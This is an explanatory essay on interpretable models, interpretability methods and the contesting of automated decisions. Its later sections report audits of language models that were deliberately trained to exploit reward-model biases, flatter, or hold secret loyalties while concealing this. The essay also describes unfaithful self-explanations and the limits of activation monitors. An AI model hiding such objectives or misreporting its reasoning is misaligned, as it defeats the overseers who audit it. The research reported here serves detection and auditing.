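The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and about as accurate as boosted trees on readmission. Logistic regression did worst on both tasks, which suggests that the choice of readable model matters. Much of its deficit on pneumonia may come from using ranges that medical experts had set for numbers such as age, instead of the exact values. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

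In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable and opaque entries. Finite data usually allow many models of similar accuracy, so Rudin expects at least one of them to be readable.

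Being able to read a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results, then finding and fixing mistakes in the data.

All this evidence comes from people who develop readable models, but broader comparisons support part of it. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and readability for tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the lender's). Billa and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Additive models with pairs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting quantities, and plain linear models were worst.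 Most methods were about equally good at sorting cases into two classes. The study included no opaque models, so it can show how much accuracy varies among readable models but not how their accuracy compares with that of opaque ones.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared readable and opaque models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The researchers tuned the models carefully and also combined several tuned versions of each. The four highest-ranked models were all opaque, two neural networks and two boosted-tree models, although the comparison included a version of the additive model with pairs. On small datasets, a neural network already trained on other tables performed best by a wide margin. Combining all the models gave better results than any single model.

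An organisation that wants the highest accuracy on tabular data would therefore probably choose an opaque system. But the ranking uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one model beats another, not by how much. A model that lost by a thousandth on every dataset would rank last. The lender would need to know how many more defaults the opaque system would catch among its own customers, which it could find out by training both models and comparing them.

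Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 survey, accepts that complexity doesn't guarantee accuracy, but argues that more complex models can be more accurate when the function to be learned is complex and the data are plentiful and varied. Images and text often meet these conditions.

Rudin describes image-recognition networks to which Chen, Li and colleagues added a last stage that compares images with prototypes. The prototypes are parts of the training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and are chosen during training. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype, and a weighted sum of the similarities determines the species. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The reader can see which prototypes matched and how much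 each one counted. But the earlier layers still compute the similarity, so the reader can't tell whether two heads matched because of their markings or because of the lighting.

Text is even harder for readable models to handle. A readable model can give points for each word in a loan applicant's letter, but "paid late, never defaulted" and "defaulted, never paid late" contain the same words, so they would get the same score. No readable model handles text nearly as well as large language models do. An employer who wants to screen CVs with a readable model first has to reduce each CV to a few features or concepts, and loses any information those features or concepts leave out.

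### What reading a model leaves open

A readable model can have too many terms for anyone to read in full. The additive model for hospital readmission has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues present it one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much they raise that patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest terms include 19 inpatient stays in the past year and large doses of an antibiotic. These contributions are exact, unlike LIME's, but together they add only about 1.5 points to the score. That is about 30% of the almost 5 points needed to get from the average patient's risk of 9% to 93%. The researchers say that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, and that experts can understand these terms together. A doctor may have time to study a list that long for an unusual case, but is unlikely to have time to do so for every discharge. A short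 extract from a readable model therefore leaves out much of the calculation, as a letter with four reasons does, although a sceptical reader can ask for the rest.

A readable formula can still use opaque features. The loan rule takes off 15 points for a flagged postcode, but doesn't show who compiled the list of flagged postcodes or how many defaults put a postcode on it. If the lender replaced the entire rule with "approve if the credit agency's score is at least 600", anyone could read it, but applicants would learn nothing from it. Ordinary measurements can also mislead. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of zero, because the hospitals entered zero when the rate was normal or hadn't been measured. A reader who didn't know this could badly misinterpret the graph. However, the graph's odd shape also led the researchers to discover that the data contain no heart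 rates between 40 and 120.

A person can also read a rule perfectly without knowing whether it is right. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out that the second is an accident of the data. They warn against reading any of the graphs as cause and effect, because adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the graphs for the other features. Answering such questions takes more data or knowledge from outside the model, just as the lender would need repayment records to defend its 10-point penalty.

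Whether a rule is right also depends on what people use it for. Caruana (2022) calls the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen to patients under the care they normally receive. For them, the lower risk it predicts for patients with asthma is correct. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care, so it has to correct the asthma graph before using the model.

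## Reading the inside of a trained neural network

The pneumonia team gave up on its neural networks because nobody could check what else they had learned. An employer who screens CVs with a language model has the same problem, and swapping the names on many CVs can't show why the model rejected Neil. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the cause of an answer inside the network. Each of its methods shows part of what happens there. The usual mistake is to find a concept in the network and assume that it affected the answer.

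### Probes

As a language model processes a CV, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Later layers use these to compute the answer. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the activations, but a single activation rarely has a clear meaning. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so each unit helps represent many concepts.

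A probe tests whether the activations contain information about one chosen concept. The researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text by whether it involves the concept, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. A simple version subtracts the average activation for all texts from the average for texts with the concept. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new text by how far the text's activation extends in that direction. Probes take little compute to train, but each one covers only the concept that somebody thought to test.

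A probe for gender would probably succeed on Neil's CV, if only because the model has to choose between "he" and "she" when it writes about him. This wouldn't show that gender affected the recommendation. Consider two tiny invented networks, each of which holds two numbers after reading a CV. One is years of experience and the other is gender, coded as +1 for men and −1 for women. Each network recommends an interview if its result is above zero:

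first network: experience − 6.5
second network: experience − 6 − 0.5 × gender

Neil and Neila both have six years of experience. The first network scores both −0.5 and rejects them. The second scores Neil −0.5 and Neila +0.5, so only she gets an interview. A probe can read gender perfectly from either network, but only the second network uses it.

### Patching

Patching tests whether the network uses a value. The researcher runs the model on both CVs and records the activations. They then run it on Neil's CV again, replace one internal value with the value from Neila's run, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. They measure how much the answer changes. In the first invented network, changing the gender value from +1 to −1 leaves the result at −0.5. In the second, the result rises to +0.5 and Neil gets the interview.

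A real network has thousands of places where the researcher could make the swap. Replacing every activation would reproduce Neila's result, but replacing too few might leave the answer unchanged because other parts of the network also carry information about the name. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the name had no effect.

A swap can also put the network into a state that no real text would produce. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to make Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku give a synonym of "small" where the prompt asked for an antonym. This worked only when they made the activity associated with synonyms about four times as strong as normal. The result shows that this activity can control the answer, but it's less clear how much it matters at its normal strength.

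### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers need to know what to swap, and individual activations are poor candidates because each mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. Its input is an activation vector x from one layer of the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

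The first step turns x into a much longer list f, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second step tries to rebuild x from that list. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to keep the rebuilding error small while using few entries. A common loss function is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every nonzero entry. Usually fewer than 1% of the entries are active for any one input. Researchers call the entries features, but these are internal features produced by training, unlike input features such as income or postcode. Ideally, each internal feature represents one concept.

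The penalty on feature strength can make weak signals disappear. If λ is 1, an internal feature with a strength of 2 adds 2 to the loss, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 2. A name that slightly shifts a hiring decision might produce a signal too weak to be included as a feature.

Kim and colleagues describe other failures. Some internal features are active on texts with nothing in common. Two features may split one concept at an arbitrary boundary, though each can look sensible on its own. In a related failure called absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but is inactive in some cases, which another feature covers. For example, a "male first name" feature might be active for Peter and David but not for Neil, because another feature responds to that name. Someone who saw that the "male first name" feature was inactive on Neil's CV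 could wrongly conclude that the model had not used his gender.

### Who labels the internal features

The features an autoencoder produces have numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher reads passages that activate it and looks for what they share. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". The second responds to misspellings, but a careless reader might label it "friends and letters".

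Autoencoders for language models typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 internal features. According to Kim and colleagues, studies often check only about a hundred by hand, which is less than 1% of the features in even the smallest of these autoencoders. Language models write the rest of the labels and also score them, for instance by testing whether a label helps to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. No correct labels exist to compare them with. Different models often give the same feature contradictory labels, and different scoring methods can give conflicting results for the same label.

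A low score is also ambiguous, because the label may be wrong or the internal feature may have no consistent meaning. Kim and colleagues built a tool that helps experts tell these cases apart, starting from places where several labelling models and several scores agree. Agreement helps experts decide what to inspect, but models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistake. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

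### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs to trace how a model gets from the prompt to the answer, which a list of active internal features doesn't show. They first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the parts of the network that process each piece of text separately, using internal features that people can try to label. Like the closely related sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has a loss function that combines an error term with a penalty for activity. Substituting the transcoder for those parts of the network gives a replacement model, which is easier to follow than the original.

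For one prompt, the software then calculates how much each internal feature contributed to each later one:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight of the connection from s to t

If "Texas" has an activation of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to "say Austin". An internal feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections, so the software removes those with little influence on the answer, and researchers group similar internal features by hand.

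Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed activity for Dallas leading to activity for Texas, which combined with activity for "capital" to produce Austin. It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the activity for Texas in the original model and activated California instead, and the model answered Sacramento.

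On its own, the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. In one test on a smaller language model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's for only half the prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. Researchers can correct the mismatch for a single prompt by adding error terms, but nobody can interpret those terms. Even with the correction, the two models can react differently when someone changes an internal value, and the differences grow from layer to layer. Researchers also hold fixed which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so the graphs don't explain why it draws on them. If Neil's name mattered because it made the model attend more to the gaps in his employment, an attribution graph could miss that.

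### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known attribution graph is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with 95. Ameisen and colleagues labelled the features by running the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which sums activated each feature. They found that the calculation splits into parallel paths.

One path works out the last digit. Some internal features respond to a number ending in 6 and others to a number ending in 9. Together they activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table. That feature then activates another for sums ending in 5.

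Meanwhile, other internal features estimate the size of the answer. Features for numbers "near 36" and "near 60" activate another for sums near 92. Combining this estimate with the final digit, 5, gives 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then suppressed parts of this calculation in the original model. Suppressing the internal features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That answer is consistent with the model using 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the two separate paths, but the graph evidently doesn't capture everything about how the model chooses the last digit.

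Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the answer in one word, then asked how it had worked that out. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same internal features as before and no sign of the procedure the model described. They suggest that the model learned the two skills separately, adding by whatever calculation gave correct answers in training and explaining addition by imitating the explanations in its training text.

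The description is plausible because it matches how people add on paper, but it is unfaithful. A developer who trusted it after a wrong sum would look for a mistake in carrying. The graph omits part of the network's activity, so it can't rule out that something like carrying happens in that part. However, Ameisen and colleagues point out that other researchers, using different methods, have also found language models adding through several rough calculations in parallel.

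### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method called the Jacobian lens that translates activations directly into words. They wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words, even when it doesn't mention them.

A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here shows how a small change to each activation in a middle layer would change each activation in the last layer. The researchers calculate this table for many positions in 1,000 prompts and average the results:

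J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation in the middle layer, and h_final is the activation in the last layer at the same or a later position. To read a new activation, the method multiplies it by J and applies the model's normal final step, which turns activations into a score for each word. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies the final step directly to the middle-layer activation, without J, and works less well in earlier layers.

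When prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

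The researchers also built ordinary probes for the unstated middle steps and split each probe's direction into two parts. The first part, made up of directions that the lens associates with words, accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe. Swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the part that the lens reads. Most of what the probes had picked up therefore had little effect of its own on the answer.

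### When a concept is present and unused

The lens can mislead in the same way as a probe. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and set it different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The model now answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it didn't use the concept in that form for this task, even though the lens showed it.

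A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. The researchers gave the model text with lines of a fixed width. When it continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have used the line length somehow. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping number directions made no difference. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked for the line length or asked a question that depended on it. The same swap then changed the model's answer.

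A bias against Neil could work like the line breaks. If training had made a slight preference for female names automatic, the lens might show nothing about gender even though his name tipped the decision. If "male" did appear, that wouldn't show that it had counted against him. The employer's experts would have to swap it and see whether the recommendation changed.

The lens can sometimes show an objection that the model doesn't express. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of options, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, naming the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had chosen. Anyone who read only the argument would have taken it for the reason behind the choice.

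The lens can't name some concepts, because it works with single entries in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. Its output is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together with no indication of how they relate. Little of its output from the first third of the layers makes sense, and some lists from later layers are unintelligible too. Gurnee and colleagues say that monitoring with the lens isn't enough to rule out hidden plans. Most of their evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although other researchers have begun to use the method. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for instance, uses it to describe directions in a model's activations as short lists of words.

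### Searching a model for a planted flaw

Researchers can test the value of internal access by checking whether it helps people find a fault they don't already know about. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The model had learned that the systems that scored its answers during training had biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It exploited these biases and concealed that it was doing so. Three of the teams identified the objective. All three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies.

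The successful teams could search the training data as well as examine the weights, and a planted objective leaves obvious traces in that data. The result is often taken as support for internal access, but it can't show how much the weights contributed on their own. The experiment involved only one model and four teams, so it also provides little evidence about how often either kind of access would succeed.

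Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared near the top of its lists, even for an ordinary question like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither word. But the researchers already knew the objective and counted these two words specifically. An auditor who didn't know it might have overlooked them among more prominent, unremarkable words such as "chat" and "assistant".

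In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically. They made 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained each version not to admit its behaviour. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. Another model judged whether any of the guesses was right.

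The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with its best tool, which did not look inside the model. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings of texts, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format, where its training to conceal the behaviour had less effect.

Tools that used the network's activations did worse than this. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. One tool, meant to push the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

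This result is discouraging for sparse autoencoders, but it partly reflects how the agent used them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues that the agent ignored, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. The autoencoder tool also showed the agent only the most active internal features in one layer on 50 general prompts. A human specialist with more time and freedom might have found more. Even so, an auditor with a limited budget should probably start with varied prompts and look inside the model later, to test a specific suspicion.

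### Coverage, cost and access

Internal analysis of a single recommendation often fails to produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that attribution graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Most of the prompts they describe in detail are short, whereas a CV contains hundreds of words, many of which may slightly affect the recommendation.

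Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing power, and it has to be done before anyone can trace a prompt. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million internal features. A specialist then has to work through a graph that, even after software has simplified it, often has hundreds of internal features and tens of thousands of connections. The lens takes much less work, because its averaged table needs calculating only once for each model.

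Every method in this section except the purely behavioural audits requires access to the model's weights. People can try the lens on open models, and *J-Space*, a post on the Hugging Face site, reproduces a small example that way. An employer who pays to use a company's model over the internet usually can't apply the lens to it, and neither can Neil. For most commercial systems, only the developer and the auditors it admits can inspect the model's internals.

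The table compares internal analysis with the other ways of explaining a recommendation.

| Approach | What it observes | What it guarantees | Who can use it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | Outputs for altered inputs, and in some methods gradients | A counterfactual is true of the model. Shapley values add up to the difference from the reference, but may not predict the effect of a change | Anyone who can submit test cases, although gradient methods need the weights | Methods disagree, averages hide joint effects, and a provider can choose the explanation it prefers |
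| A model's stated reasons | Text that the model writes before or after its answer | Nothing about the computation, although readers can check the facts it mentions | Anyone who receives the text, but providers often withhold the chain of thought | The text omits causes such as a name, or describes a method that the model didn't use |
| Readable model | The whole calculation from features to recommendation | The explanation matches the calculation exactly | Anyone whom the owner allows to see the model | It can be too long to follow or rely on opaque features, and it handles text and images poorly |
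| Internal analysis | Part of the network's activity on one input | A successful swap shows that the swapped activity can change this answer | Specialists who have the weights | It misses parts of the computation, depends on uncertain labels, and can mistake a concept that is present for one that the model uses |

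## What an explanation can show about an error

The refused loan applicant may learn from one of these methods that the postcode flag lowered their score by 25 points. They still don't know whether the refusal was a mistake, or whether the lender's model has a fault that also affects other people. These questions can have different answers. If a clerk mistyped the postcode, the refusal is wrong even though the model works as intended. If the list of flagged postcodes is out of date, the model has a systematic fault. But someone with a wrongly flagged postcode, an income of 20 and a debt of 30 (in thousands) would score only 20 without the flag, so correcting the list wouldn't get them the loan.

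### Two ways a refusal can be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by two standards. A refusal misjudges the outcome if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It misjudges the evidence if people with the applicant's features repay often enough to meet the lender's own requirement. By the second standard, the lender should

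approve if p(x) > τ

where p(x) is the true probability that someone with features x repays, and τ is the threshold the lender has chosen. What the lender actually does is

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the applicant's data as the lender recorded them. The two results can differ because the estimate is wrong or because the data are.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.8, and 70 of every 100 people with the applicant's income, debt and postcode would repay. The evidence then warrants refusing all 100, including the 70 who would repay. Those 70 refusals are errors about the outcome, which the lender accepted when it set the threshold, but it can't find out which people they affect.

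The framework covers cases where the lender fails to follow its own standards, but not objections to the standards themselves, such as that 0.8 is too strict or that neighbours' defaults shouldn't count against anyone.

### What a surprising explanation proves

People often suspect an error because an explanation clashes with what they know. Another applicant with a flagged postcode has an income of 72 and a debt of 11. The lender's rule scores the application 40 and refuses it, but with a debt of 10 it would have scored 51 and been approved. A loan officer might object that two people who differ by 1,000 of debt should get the same decision. If the officer is right, the rule gets one of the two cases wrong, but the error could be either the refusal at a debt of 11 or the approval at a debt of 10.

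Freiesleben and colleagues prove in general that if a person and a close counterfactual deserve the same decision and the model treats them differently, the model makes an error somewhere near that person, though not necessarily in their case. In a slightly adjusted version of their counterexample, applicants are placed on a scale from 0 to 1 by their true probability of repaying, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. In the lower half of the scale, the model's estimate is twice the true probability. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while one at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and receives a loan. Both should have been refused, so the first applicant could correctly point out that the model is inconsistent but would still have no claim to the loan.

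A conflict with LIME's explanation proves even less. Suppose LIME shows that a higher income lowers the estimated chance of repayment, and the officer rightly believes that a higher income should raise it. If LIME's line fits well enough, some nearby estimate must be wrong, but every nearby decision could still be right. For example, the model might give one applicant a 90% chance of repaying and another with a slightly higher income 85%, when both estimates should be above the 80% threshold.

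These results depend on the officer's intuition being correct, which it may not be. For example, a lender can rightly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

The researchers also trained a decision tree on 800 German credit records and tested it on another 200. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, though asking for more money shouldn't normally help. They chose this case because its counterfactual was the closest among all the refusals. The tree was a poor model, classifying 68% of the test cases correctly when approving everyone would have been right for 70%. The odd explanation is a good reason to doubt the tree, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid.

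### Evidence that could overturn the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear more directly on the case: disagreement among equally good models, errors in the recorded data, and relevant facts the model was never given.

Models can disagree because developers make many choices that the data can't settle. A different type of model, learning rate or random seed could have produced one that predicts just as well overall but judges some individuals differently. Suppose the lender trains 100 models through the same selection process, and 30 of them approve the applicant. If the evidence warrants approval, the other 70 are wrong. If it warrants refusal, the 30 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random from this process has an estimated chance of at least 30% of getting this applicant wrong:

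lower bound = min(30/100, 70/100) = 0.30

This figure describes the process that produced the lender's model, not the probability that this particular refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, the lender's model is one of the 70 that got it right. The bound would also be 0.30 if 70 models approved the applicant and 30 refused, which would be a much stronger case for the loan. The applicant can fairly say that 30 of 100 equally defensible models would have approved them, so luck played a part. That is a good reason for a person to look at the application again, but a weaker reason to approve it, since most of the models refuse.

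Agreement among the models wouldn't prove the refusal right either. If all 100 learned from the same out-of-date list of postcodes, they could all refuse the applicant, and the estimated bound would then be zero. The applicant also can't produce this evidence, because only the lender can train the models. Freiesleben and colleagues want the lender to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, which would make it harder for the lender to select models that support the refusal.

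An error in the data is simpler to argue about. If the applicant's postcode flag is a clerical error, their correct score is 55, and the lender's rule approves them. To uphold the refusal, the lender would have to dispute its own model. But if the flag were correct and the applicant's income were really 70 instead of 60, the score would rise only from 30 to 35, and the refusal would stand. Applicants therefore need to see their recorded data and try corrected values on the model, which the researchers call "what-if" access. An explanation can draw attention to the flag, but the applicant has to prove the error from the records.

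The model may also lack a fact that matters. A student whom a detector flags for cheating can produce drafts and a version history that the detector did not use. The loan applicant might show that an employer has agreed to pay off their debt next month. The refusal can then be wrong given everything the lender now knows, even if it is right given the three features in the model.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision should rest on all the available evidence. They offer a proof that, with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of decisions that misjudge the outcome. This holds for a decision threshold of 0.5, but at other thresholds extra evidence can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have at least an 80% chance of repaying, and each of 200 applicants appears to have an 85% chance. The lender approves them all, and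 30 default. New evidence then splits the group into 100 people with a 95% chance and 100 with a 75% chance. The lender now approves only the first 100, of whom 5 default, and refuses 75 people who would have repaid. The number of mistakes rises from 30 to 80. The lender may still be better off, because a threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a default costs four times as much as a missed good loan.

New facts are also harder to handle than corrected ones. The lender usually has no model that includes them, so someone has to judge how much they matter, and applicants will tend to submit only the facts that help them. The researchers argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all this evidence. That is plausible for personal data and the right to express a point of view, which the regulation mentions, but it does not mention training 100 models.

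### Evidence that could start a review

Evidence too weak to overturn a decision may still be a good reason to look at it again. Huang and Grote (2026) make this distinction in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* and argue that information supports contesting a decision if it shows a possibility of error serious enough to trigger a review. They don't discuss Freiesleben and colleagues' theorems, but the two positions are compatible, since the theorems' authors accept that an error near the case can be a starting point. A review costs a lender much less than a bad loan, so the odd jump between debts of 10 and 11 could justify one. But most models make errors somewhere, and a lender that investigated every oddity would spend much of its time on sound decisions.

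Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting a decision when they involve something the decision-maker shouldn't have considered. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a company would have hired Kenji if he'd had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. He can object to the role of race even if the extra year of experience is the smaller change. Neil can object too, because his CV got an interview only under the name Neila. This comparison doesn't show whether the employer should have interviewed Neil or rejected Neila, but he can demand a new decision that ignores his name without settling that.

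Kenji may never see the counterfactual he needs, because the company can choose to tell him only about the extra year of experience. Checking each forbidden feature separately can also miss discrimination. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but interview her if she were a white man. With two such features there are three combinations of changes to check, and with five there are 31. Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask a model their own what-if questions, with help from case workers who know the law and the system. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information.

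They think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find clerical errors. If the bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio, she would notice the mistake only if her explanation happened to include that ratio. The bank could instead ask her to check her record.

A bad reason is easily mistaken for a wrong result, as another of their examples shows. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Huang and Grote treat this as evidence that the model is probably wrong about him. It undermines the model's apparent reason, but thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction could still be correct.

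### Shortcuts in photographs and X-rays

Developers are usually more interested in a fault that will produce many strange decisions than in a single one. A common fault is relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the task and fails elsewhere. A model with this fault can still get most test cases right, because the test data usually contain the same cue.

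*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example. It examined two image classifiers trained on a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The heat maps for one, a neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider. The heat maps for the other, an older type of classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags were distinctive of horse photographs.

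The heat map suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag but could not confirm it, so the researchers tested this by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to horse.

Thousands of heat maps are too many to study one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, which computes a heat map for every image and groups similar maps for a person to inspect. For the older classifier, it found four ways of recognising a horse. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on source tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting the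 maps themselves. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the mostly plain blue padding that software had added to make their images square.

Medical images contain similar cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a network for detecting pneumonia that relied on marks specific to each hospital. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, recognising the hospital helps a network guess the diagnosis without examining the lungs.

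DeGrave and colleagues found that neural networks were using shortcuts to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, according to *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021). Their heat maps and computer-generated images showed that, for most X-rays, the networks relied on regions outside the lungs. The 2021 paper's own data could also have allowed shortcuts. It compared 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 X-rays of patients with other kinds of pneumonia, and the pneumonia X-rays were all taken before COVID-19 emerged. Any change in equipment or labelling between the two periods could have helped a network tell the groups apart.

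Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, say that standard evaluation can't easily identify such faults without explanations. That is true when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Testing on data from elsewhere can reveal that something is wrong. The 2021 paper cites researchers who noticed a performance gap when they trained a model on public X-rays and tested it on private ones. But a heat map may identify the cue the model is using, which a drop in accuracy doesn't do.

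### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

These successes suggest that a developer could find an unknown shortcut by examining explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates the patient's stage of bone development, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a visual cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%.

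They then compared the heat maps of faulty and sound networks. The table shows how closely the maps for images with a tag matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and two unrelated images score close to 0.

| Heat-map method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
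| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

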